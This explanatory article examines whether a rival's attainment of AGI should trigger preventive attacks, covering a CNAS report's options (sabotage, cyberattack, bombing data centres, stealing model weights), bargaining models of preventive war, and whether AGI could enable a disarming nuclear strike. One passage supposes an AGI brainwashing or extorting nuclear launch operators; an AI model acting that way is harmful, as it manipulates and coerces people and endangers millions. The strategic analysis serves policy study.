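# A rival's attainment of artificial general intelligence as a threshold for pre-emptive action

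## What has been proposed, and the terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Some strategists ask whether a government should be ready to sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme before it produces AGI, or as soon as it does. Most of them have the United States and China in mind. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that Jacob Stokes published on 27 August 2026, brought the question to the press of several countries that September. Stokes is deputy head of the Indo-Pacific programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defence and China policy. He advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice-president.

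Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive, and uses what he calls "informed speculation" to reason about the rivalry between the two countries. Much of the report concerns matters other than force, such as how AGI might or might not add to a state's power, what Beijing wants from AI, and what diplomacy could do. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), the think tank's digest of its work on China, introduces the report as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides and does not mention strikes.

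### What Stokes recommends and what he lists

The report closes with nine recommendations for American policymakers. Most have little to do with stopping anyone by force. For instance, Stokes wants Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and to cushion AGI's effects on society. Three of the nine directly concern attack.

He wants the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, along with key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. The most tangible input is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, training a model can take a cluster of more than 100,000 graphics processors, and answering users' queries takes about half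 the power of a training facility.

He also recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would play through an imagined crisis to find out when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Such an exercise would not commit anyone to act, but the intervention being explored would come before China has the technology.

The remaining recommendation is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The obvious target would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists leaked weights as one way a country that is behind could catch up quickly, along with distillation, the training of a weaker system to imitate a stronger one. Theft would be meant to let the United States match China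 but, unlike sabotage, would leave China's system running. Stokes doubts that Washington is ready to attempt it. As the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), he concedes that the American government and its intelligence agencies have not organised themselves for this kind of espionage for decades.

Stokes's report treats sabotage, cyberattack and bombing differently, as things that a "laggard state" could do once the other side is ahead. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes the passage on sabotage, which covers physical infiltration and cyber operations. Stokes thinks that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already treat such attacks to some extent as normal conduct below the threshold of war. *Съветник на Обама*, a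 Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg, relays this reasoning. Stokes observes that conventional munitions can destroy a data centre, but he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to escalate. *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, from Azernews, quotes this assessment. Bombing would also cross a line that neither country has yet crossed with the other.

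At an online event on 3 September he went somewhat further, saying that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to the policy. This is still advice about preparation, but it assumes that some evidence could justify a strike.

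### How the press, China and American critics responded

Much of the coverage presented the options as recommendations. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German article whose title means "crazy proposal", said that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, calls the strikes a recommendation, though the monitor states that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Wilkins writes that the laggard state "could" attempt sabotage, while TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says that the United States "should". TechRadar, Wilkins and Dir.bg also say that Stokes considers AGI inevitable, although he expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge.

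The journalists had some basis for the connection, however, because an exercise on when to intervene, and a request that agencies work out what would justify intervention, are steps towards having a strike available. Stokes recommends preparing to make a decision, and lists bombing among the options a government might then choose.

Some of the coverage also failed to separate AGI from superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. WinFuture and Wilkins both describe AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence. Superintelligence is a more demanding standard, and nobody knows how long it would take to get there from AGI. If a government set its threshold at AGI and its rival took AGI to mean superintelligence, the government would be ready to attack while the rival still thought itself safe.

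In China, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its editorial stresses CNAS's closeness to official Washington. CNAS's founders include Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, and the newspaper fears that extreme ideas could become policy as people move between think tanks and government. It also argues that treating any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids as a strategic threat would set a precedent that puts every country's at risk. The editorial is less convincing when it presents Stokes's remark about working back from the science as an admission that the aim was always to influence policy, because he was describing how officials once came to understand nuclear weapons.

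Guancha grants that a think-tank report is not an American government decision, but says that open discussion of such strikes is enough to poison the atmosphere. This objection has some merit. A Chinese official deciding how to protect a data centre must plan for what the United States might do, so the difference between an option and a recommendation matters less to that official than to an American reader who wants to know what Stokes believes.

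The coverage quotes William Hartung more than any other American critic. He studies the arms industry for the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit group in Washington. Guancha reports his two objections, that a strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be reckless to attack data centres over how somebody might or might not use them in the future. Futurism objected to the premise instead. It said that AGI "remains a fantasy", in words quoted by Azernews, and that fear of it could serve to justify preparations for war. This is a weak reply to Stokes, because governments hold exercises for events that may never happen. It is a stronger argument against any official who would act on a belief that the rival is close to AGI.

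TechRadar asked whether the same reasoning would justify China in bombing American data centres. Stokes cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the United States leads China in advanced models by some months. He worries about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps through robotics. But on the estimate he cites, China is the country that is behind, so whatever the argument allows a trailing country to do, China could do first.

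### Four phases, and a race that China may not be running

Stokes sorts the choices both governments would face into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do, so there is no longer a threshold to enforce. His proposed exercise concerns how to keep China from developing AGI at all, so it belongs to the first two phases. The passage on sabotage refers to the leading state's AGI systems, which places it in the third. Guancha reports that he also considers strikes before China has developed AGI.

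Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence turns out to be neither discrete nor observable. These are separate problems. If AGI comes through a long run of small improvements, there is no particular day on which a country acquires it, and even perfect intelligence-gathering could not identify one. If it does arrive on a particular day, but inside a laboratory closed to outsiders, the rival may miss it. Better spying could help with the second problem but not the first.

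He also doubts that the two countries are running the same race. To judge how far China is pursuing AGI, he considers four "lenses", or interpretations, and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. If this is right, an American strike might hit people who were mainly trying to build useful software and robots, and who had come near AGI, if at all, largely as a by-product.

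There is some evidence on the other side. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, appeared in the newspaper of China's armed forces. Rong and Hu work at China's National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Their article is good evidence that serious people in the Chinese military think about AGI, but poor evidence that the state has made AGI its goal, just as an American analyst's article on the same subject for a staff college would not show that Washington had done so.

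### Pre-emption and prevention

Writers on this subject often say "pre-emptive" when they mean "preventive". A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the enemy is about to strike, as when a government sees the other side fuelling missiles for launch and fires first. A preventive attack is made when no strike is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, as when a government bombs a factory years before it produces a missile.

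Nearly everything proposed against a rival's AGI is prevention. While both states are still pursuing the technology, an attack on the other's laboratories is an attempt to head off a future danger. In the second phase, an attack would still be prevention, because the rival is about to finish a machine, not to attack anybody. The language tends to become imprecise here because "on the cusp" suggests imminence, but the imminence of AGI is different from the imminence of war. Even in the third phase, bombing the rival's data centres would count as pre-emption only if the attacker had evidence that the rival was about to strike, with or without AGI.

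Writers still often use "pre-emption" to mean prevention. CNAS (2025), in an extract from an article for The Dispatch, describes one pole of the American debate as military pre-emption "to ensure no one can build such a capability", which would be purely preventive. Global Times attributes the idea of a "preemptive strike" to Stokes, whereas Guancha uses the Chinese term for a preventive strike. The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, correctly describes the sabotage as preventive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of AI development, wrote in 2023 that countries must be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He feared the AI itself, rather than a particular rival or an imminent attack by one.

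There is one serious argument for the looser word. If AGI gave a state, within days, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state, the last chance to act would come before the rival had visibly prepared to attack. On this view, the danger is imminent even if an attack is not. The argument applies imminence to the loss of one's own opportunity to act instead of the rival's intentions, and it depends on the claim about speed. Stokes gives reason to doubt that claim, because a state would first have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and sometimes it might not be able to convert AGI into power at all. The choice of word matters because lawyers attach great weight to imminence.

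### What any threshold needs

In this debate, a threshold is a condition that a government defines in advance and that is meant to trigger a planned response once it is met. A threshold is useful only if the government can tell when the condition has been met and the response would do more good than harm.

The condition for pre-emptive action has to separate the dangerous case from ordinary progress in AI. "China has AGI" does not do so as it stands, because two competent analysts with different definitions could disagree about the same system. Knowing whether the condition has been met is a further problem, and TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China has AGI in the first place. The evidence must also become conclusive in time, because a strike on one site is too late once the rival has copied its model weights to a dozen.

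An attack has to be better than the alternatives as well as better than doing nothing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes one alternative, which is to make the US AI ecosystem resilient enough to reduce the danger of conflict without disrupting American progress. Governments may find restraint difficult, even where it would serve them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the United States and China as players in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation yields the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. That result holds for one round between players who never meet again, whereas Washington and Beijing deal with each other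 repeatedly.

The three requirements depend on one another. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the rival has met the condition, and *s* the probability that an attack would then succeed. Let *B* be the harm that a successful attack would avert, and *C* the losses from attacking, which the attacker bears whether or not the intelligence was right. The attack is worth making only if *p* × *s* × *B* is greater than *C*. If *p* and *s* are each one half, the harm averted must be more than four times the losses, and those losses have to include some chance of the nuclear war that Hartung had in mind.

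## How an expected shift in power can lead to preventive war

That inequality leaves out the rival's response. A government that feared an attack on its AI programme could offer inspections, a slower schedule or a share of the benefits. Because war destroys lives and resources on both sides, some offer should exist that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops states from finding it.

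Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.6 from war and the weaker 0.2, so any settlement that gives the stronger between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than a war would. The usual account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, does not explain why the two states would fail to reach such a settlement. The rising state does not want to fight while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to avoid war.

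Fearon finds two convincing reasons why bargaining fails. First, governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and have reasons to misrepresent them. Second, a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain, which he calls a commitment problem. This problem can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other, and Fearon attributes preventive war to it.

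He also considered prizes that cannot be divided, which might seem to fit a race where the winner takes everything. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that fighting over such prizes is also a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as war, and avoid the losses from fighting. They fight because nothing would make the loser of the draw hand over the prize.

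### The promise a rising state cannot make

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war settles the issue as it likes for all later periods. The rising state would win with probability *p*₁ in the first period and with a higher probability, *p*₂, in every period after that. Once it is stronger, it will demand the most that the declining state would concede rather than fight. It can promise today to ask for less later, but it will then have every reason to break the promise, and no higher authority can enforce it.

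The most a rising state can offer to avoid war is the whole prize in the first period. If that leaves the declining state worse off than war would, no offer will prevent a war. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning a war in the first and second periods, *δ* the discount factor (how much next period counts compared with this one), and *c* the declining state's cost of fighting. Fearon shows that the declining state will attack when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², which means that it expects to lose enough power relative to its cost of fighting.

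The declining state in this model attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" from a stronger rival, even if it does not expect to be attacked. An American official could be sure that Beijing would never start a war, or a Chinese official that Washington would not, and still worry that AGI would let the other side dictate terms on trade or Taiwan. Showing goodwill would not remove the problem, because each government in the model already knows exactly what the other wants. The declining state has a commitment problem too, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms. If it could, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to fight now.

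Fearon illustrates this with 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Austria-Hungary feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise never to push hard enough there to endanger Austria-Hungary. But nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia had grown stronger, so there was little point in offering it.

Repeated dealings can sometimes make promises hold, as in a game like Root's, where players who meet again can punish earlier sabotage. This does not work for Fearon's two gunslingers, who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of later punishment cannot deter either of them, because the victim would be dead. Fearon uses the example to explain pre-emptive war, but it would also apply to AGI if a single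 betrayal could give one state a permanent advantage.

Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to superintelligence. States normally have some reason to keep treaties, because they lose trade and military cooperation if they break them. But other states by definition cannot constrain a state with a decisive advantage, so they could not enforce any promise it had made beforehand. Delaney adds that other countries might be glad to see a rival build superintelligence if they could be sure that the rival would share the wealth and leave them alone, but that they cannot accept having to rely on its goodwill.

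### Why speed matters as well as size

Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Each side can secure some amount by fighting, but because war is destructive, the two amounts add up to less than the whole. The difference, which peace saves, is called the bargaining surplus. War breaks out when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

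If states are patient, the declining state will fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by 40 percentage points, fighting is worthwhile only if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the prize. Even if the rising state went from certain defeat to certain victory, a war that destroyed half the prize or more would not be worth fighting.

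Speed matters because the shift in power is compared with the surplus from avoiding war in each period. A shift spread over thirty years may never exceed that surplus in any single period, so the rising state can keep the peace with a series of concessions. If the same shift happens within a few months, it may be too large for any concession to cover. The argument for preventive war therefore depends heavily on AGI arriving through a sudden breakthrough rather than gradual progress.

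*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, argues that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. It also says there is no discrete threshold that would give the United States supremacy if it crossed a week early, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. China would probably keep its standing if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. On this view, Beijing would have reason to fear a rapidly widening American lead, regardless of what the latest American system was called.

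### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a prize is worth 1 per period forever, and that each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A state would win a war against its rival with probability 0.6 today, but with probability 0.2 after the rival's breakthrough. The winner keeps the prize permanently, so war now is worth 0.6 × 10 − *c*, or 6 − *c*, to the state, where *c* is its total losses from fighting, measured on the same scale as the prize.

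If the state waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole prize for one period, worth 1. What happens next depends on whether the breakthrough is real and decisive. Both governments give this the same probability, *q*, and both learn one period later whether it is.

If there was no such breakthrough, the balance of power is unchanged, and the state can still get terms worth 6 − *c*, as much as war would bring. If the breakthrough was real and decisive, war would bring the state only 2 − *c*, which is zero or less when *c* is at least 2, so the rival can take the whole prize without a fight. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(1 − *q*)(6 − *c*), where 0.9 discounts the later terms because they begin one period from now.

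War is worthwhile only if 6 − *c* is greater than this amount, which means *q* must be greater than [1/(6 − *c*) − 0.1] ÷ 0.9.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Value of war now (6 − *c*) | Confidence needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | more than about 17% |
| 3 | 3 | more than about 26% |
| 4 | 2 | more than about 44% |
| 4.8 | 1.2 | more than about 81% |
| 5 or more | 1 or less | war never pays |

The formula for waiting holds for war costs between 2 and 6. Below 2, the state would keep part of the prize after the breakthrough, and above 6, war today would be worth less than nothing. Fearon's short inequality does not work at these costs. Taken literally, it would permit a war costing up to 32, over three times the value of the prize, because it implies that the rival would demand more than the whole prize.

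The confidence required rises at an increasing rate as the cost goes up. At a cost of 5, war is worth the same as the one period of possession that the rival can offer, so even certainty about the breakthrough would not justify an attack.

A small risk of nuclear war can eliminate this margin. Suppose a conventional war would bring a loss of 3 and a nuclear exchange would add a loss of 20, twice the value of the prize. A 5 per cent chance of the exchange adds 1 to the expected loss, which raises the confidence needed from 26 to 44 per cent. A 10 per cent chance adds 2, and then no degree of confidence is enough.

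Estimates of *q* vary widely. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had investigated the question for some time replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. At a cost of 3, someone who put the chance at 50 per cent could favour war if they thought the superintelligence was slightly more likely than not to be real. The reader's estimate would not justify war at any cost in the table.

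### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that war settles the matter permanently. Conquering the rival might do this, but bombing some data centres probably would not, because the rival can rebuild them. Suppose that victory secured the prize for only five periods, after which the rival recovered and took it. War now would then be worth about 2.5 − *c*, which is negative when *c* is 3. An attack that only delays the rival is therefore much harder to justify than the table suggests, unless the attacker can use the delay to change the balance of power permanently.

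The example also assumes that both governments hold the same belief about the breakthrough. A government might know that its own programme was going badly but be unable to prove it, since a government whose programme was succeeding would have reason to make the same claim. Delaney points out that satellites can show a data centre's size but not the algorithms it runs. A war could therefore start over a breakthrough that had not happened.

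States are also not single actors. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would improve the faction's chances of staying in power. The costs in the table would be higher than the costs to such a faction, because other people would bear much of the damage.

The example also favours peace by assuming that a state that waits can suffer nothing worse than losing the prize. People who fear superintelligence often have something worse in mind, such as the end of their state. If subjugation counted as a further loss of 5, a war that caused a loss of 5 would be worth fighting once *q* was above about 17 per cent, so the ceiling in the table would no longer hold. Anyone arguing for accepting a risk of nuclear war would probably have to reason this way. But a nuclear war could also end the state, and so could defeat in a war that it started. An official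 who counts national ruin among the risks of waiting has to count it among the risks of attacking too, and compare how likely it is in each case.

### Making the promise easier to believe

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A country with AGI might share access to the system or the wealth it produced. Sharing the model weights would give away the most strength, but it is difficult to do gradually. Powell's analysis of bargaining over strategic territory suggests that this could be a serious obstacle. States can trade land peacefully if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that causes a large shift in power can lead them to fight.

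Smaller assurances may still help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that American policymakers could make preventive war less likely by demonstrating restraint, and that adversaries might hold back if they were merely more confident that the United States would not trample them. The example partly supports this. If the rival could guarantee the state a tenth of the prize in every period after a breakthrough, the confidence needed for war at a cost of 3 would rise from 26 to 39 per cent. It is still difficult to make the guarantee believable. Delaney hopes that better lie detection might show whether leaders meant to keep their treaties, or that developers might build a superintelligence that refused to help its own government disempower other countries. Neither exists yet in a form that a rival government could rely on.

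*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Karl Mueller on how to avert attacks on AGI development. He considers protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. In the example, protection would lower the attacker's chance of success, retaliation would raise *c*, and reassurance would improve what the attacker could expect from peace. Mueller warns that it is hard to threaten retaliation when an attacker can hide its role, as it often could with sabotage or a cyberattack.

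### What Burdette and Demelash conclude

The most direct study of the question is a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025). It examines what political effects AGI would have if rapid progress continued, and in particular whether states might go to war to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to others. It does not judge whether AGI is feasible. The paper develops a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war, applies it to AGI, and works through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war.

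In Fearon's and Powell's terms, the pressure for preventive war depends on how much power leaders expect to shift, how quickly, whether an attack would succeed, how long its effects would last, and how much harm the attacker would suffer. For AGI, most of these factors are uncertain, and several point towards restraint. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of getting AGI first are smaller than people tend to expect, because rival militaries adapt and decisive victories over great powers are hard to win. The potential harm to an attacker is clearer, since both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons.

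Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. *Superpowers and AGI*, by contrast, discusses force mainly as something a "laggard state" might use against the leader.

The worked example suggests a reason for their finding. In Fearon's model, a state that alone has AGI is the declining state, because it will become weaker when its rival catches up. Suppose that its probability of winning a war is 0.8 today but would fall to 0.4 once the rival also had AGI. A war costing 5 would then be worth fighting if the state was more than about 26 per cent sure that the rival was about to catch up. In the original example, a war at that cost was never worth fighting. AGI might also make an attack less costly or more likely to succeed, though not necessarily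 enough to remove the danger of nuclear retaliation.

If the United States gets AGI first, it would therefore be more tempted than China to attack, and its target would be a Chinese programme that was about to catch up. If China gets AGI first, the roles would be reversed. In either case, a government that prepares only for a desperate attack by the country that is behind may overlook the more likely attacker.

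The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the judgement that war is unlikely, but its comparison of motives now concerns preventive "attacks" rather than preventive war. The change matters because sabotage or a limited strike need not lead to war, and an official who expects no war will estimate a much lower *c*. The official may be wrong about how the other side will respond.

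Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sums up the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a risk that people who work on AI policy, by persuading leaders that AGI will transform the world, may also persuade them that a rival's AGI is worth going to war over. Mueller likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. But keeping leaders uninformed is a poor solution, because they may later believe the first alarming report they receive.

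### The objection that states seldom fight preventive wars

Shifts in power between countries are common, and most do not lead to war. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. Fearon agrees that other causes were also needed in 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war because they feared Russia's growth, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

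Some historians give the preventive motive far more weight. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. His claim could be true even if the motive was not sufficient to cause any of those wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It says they would probably not do so over AI, partly because policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief may help prevent war for a while, but it will help less as officials gain experience of what the systems can do.

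A better reply to the objection is that the theory predicts preventive wars to be rare. Most shifts in power come from economic growth and take decades, which leaves time for concessions, so the record of peaceful shifts is weak evidence about a shift that takes months. But this also means that anyone who says AGI would be an exception has to show that the shift would be both large and fast, and cannot use the ordinary history of rising powers as evidence.

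States can also consider preventive war without any sudden shift in power, because deterrence is expensive. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Dwight Eisenhower to his secretary of state, written when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, his government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States kept paying for deterrence instead. A permanent effort to match and guard against a rival's AI could create the same temptation, even without a breakthrough.

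## Whether a rival's AGI would give it decisive power

In the worked example, both governments agreed on the chance that a breakthrough was real and decisive. In practice, people disagree widely about that chance, mostly because they disagree about whether a breakthrough would be decisive. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. AGI could make a country much richer and better armed without giving it such a lead.

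### From a small lead to a decisive one

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, explains how a country might gain such a lead by using AI to automate AI research. Researchers already use AI to help them, but the paper describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Its makers copy it 10,000 times and let the copies design their own successors. Even if all this labour made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A country that started first might then pull away from a rival that had been close behind.

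Better AI would then have to produce better weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They suggest it might yield new kinds of drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Such weapons could give a state what they call "subnuclear dominance", meaning that it could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons.

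To gain a "strategic monopoly", the state would also have to remove its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Better sensors might reveal submarines and mobile launchers, and better missile defences might stop any missiles that survived the first strike. Only this monopoly would be a fully decisive advantage. The paper's claims are mostly about what AI "may" or "might" do, so they show that a monopoly is conceivable but not how likely it is.

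A rival gains a decisive advantage only if all three steps succeed. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 51 per cent. At 45 per cent a step, it is about 9 per cent. Moderate differences over each step could therefore explain why Delaney and his reader disagreed so widely.

### Whether a disarming strike would become possible

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think it matters most whether a country that used AGI to build better weapons could also disable its rivals' nuclear forces. They grant that the only country with AGI might win any conventional war, because each data centre would give it the equivalent of millions of gifted weapons designers. But it would not rule the world if its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AGI let it disable their arsenals, it could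 demand tribute from them or annex their territory.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would give a rival decisive power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays have reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, claims that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib reply that nuclear weapons are fairly simple technology by modern standards. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and physics limits how well a submarine's engine noise travels through churning seawater. The systems that transmit launch orders might be more vulnerable.

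Fearon's model shows why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AGI would cause the kind of decline the model requires. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only through a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that AGI is unlikely to provide either. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence, so he means the argument to apply even to very powerful systems.

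A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same time, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned. If the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Against 300 launchers it is about 5 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each, at least one of the 300 would survive about a quarter of the time.

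In reality the chances would not be independent. An attacker who found a flaw in the command network might disable every launcher at once, which would make the attacker's odds much better than calculated here. Fearon answers that such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored control.

The attacker also could not test the plan realistically. A disarming strike happens once, so planners could not improve it through daily operation, as engineers can with an air traffic system. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or highly misleading. A state could rehearse parts of the strike, for instance by checking in peacetime whether its sensors could follow a rival's submarines for months. But it could not rehearse the whole operation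 against an enemy reacting to it, so its leaders would be risking their own cities on an estimate that nobody could check.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Fearon thinks that even a state without AGI would have many ways to protect its deterrent. For example, it could deploy decoys to give an attacker's sensors more objects to sort. Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all those sensors may be beyond any computer.

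The state could also make some decisions at random. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because it lacks the necessary information.

Air-gapping launch systems, or keeping them physically separate from outside networks, would protect them from most remote attacks. But people still have to operate these systems, and Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort those operators. He adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

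Better missile defence would encourage states to deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If new sensors made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

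A state can take some of these measures cheaply before its rival has AGI, but others are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened government might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. Either would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, so deterrence might survive AGI but become more likely to fail by accident. Fearon likewise accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring its own risks.

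Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite, that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. In a related essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects the means to come from AI-assisted research and development. This partly answers Fearon's point about complexity, because a state with many extra years' worth of research might build far more reliable sensors and weapons, but it does less to solve the problem of testing. Pimpale's standard for decisive advantage is also demanding, since a state must disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An American strike that disarmed only China would not meet this standard, because Russia could still retaliate. China would have to disarm both Russia and the United States.

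China has more reason than the United States to fear that a rival's AGI would threaten its nuclear deterrent. It has fewer nuclear weapons, so the United States would have fewer targets to find in a first strike than China would. China can respond by building more launchers instead of attacking data centres, and CNAS already describes its nuclear build-up as rapid.

Fearon argues more generally that if AGI could do whatever the laws of physics allow, no defence would work against it and no government, including one's own, could safely be trusted with it. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere immediately. An American official could not consistently use this assumption about AGI's power to justify both bombing Chinese laboratories and racing ahead in American ones.

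### What a state could gain without a nuclear monopoly

A state with AGI might gain a great deal even if its rivals could still retaliate, but Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what it could do with greater wealth or a stronger army. He compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to stop developing them.

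Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank and a co-author reach a similar conclusion in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They say even a state with a massive lead in AGI could not fully impose its will on an adversary that could still respond with a devastating nuclear strike.

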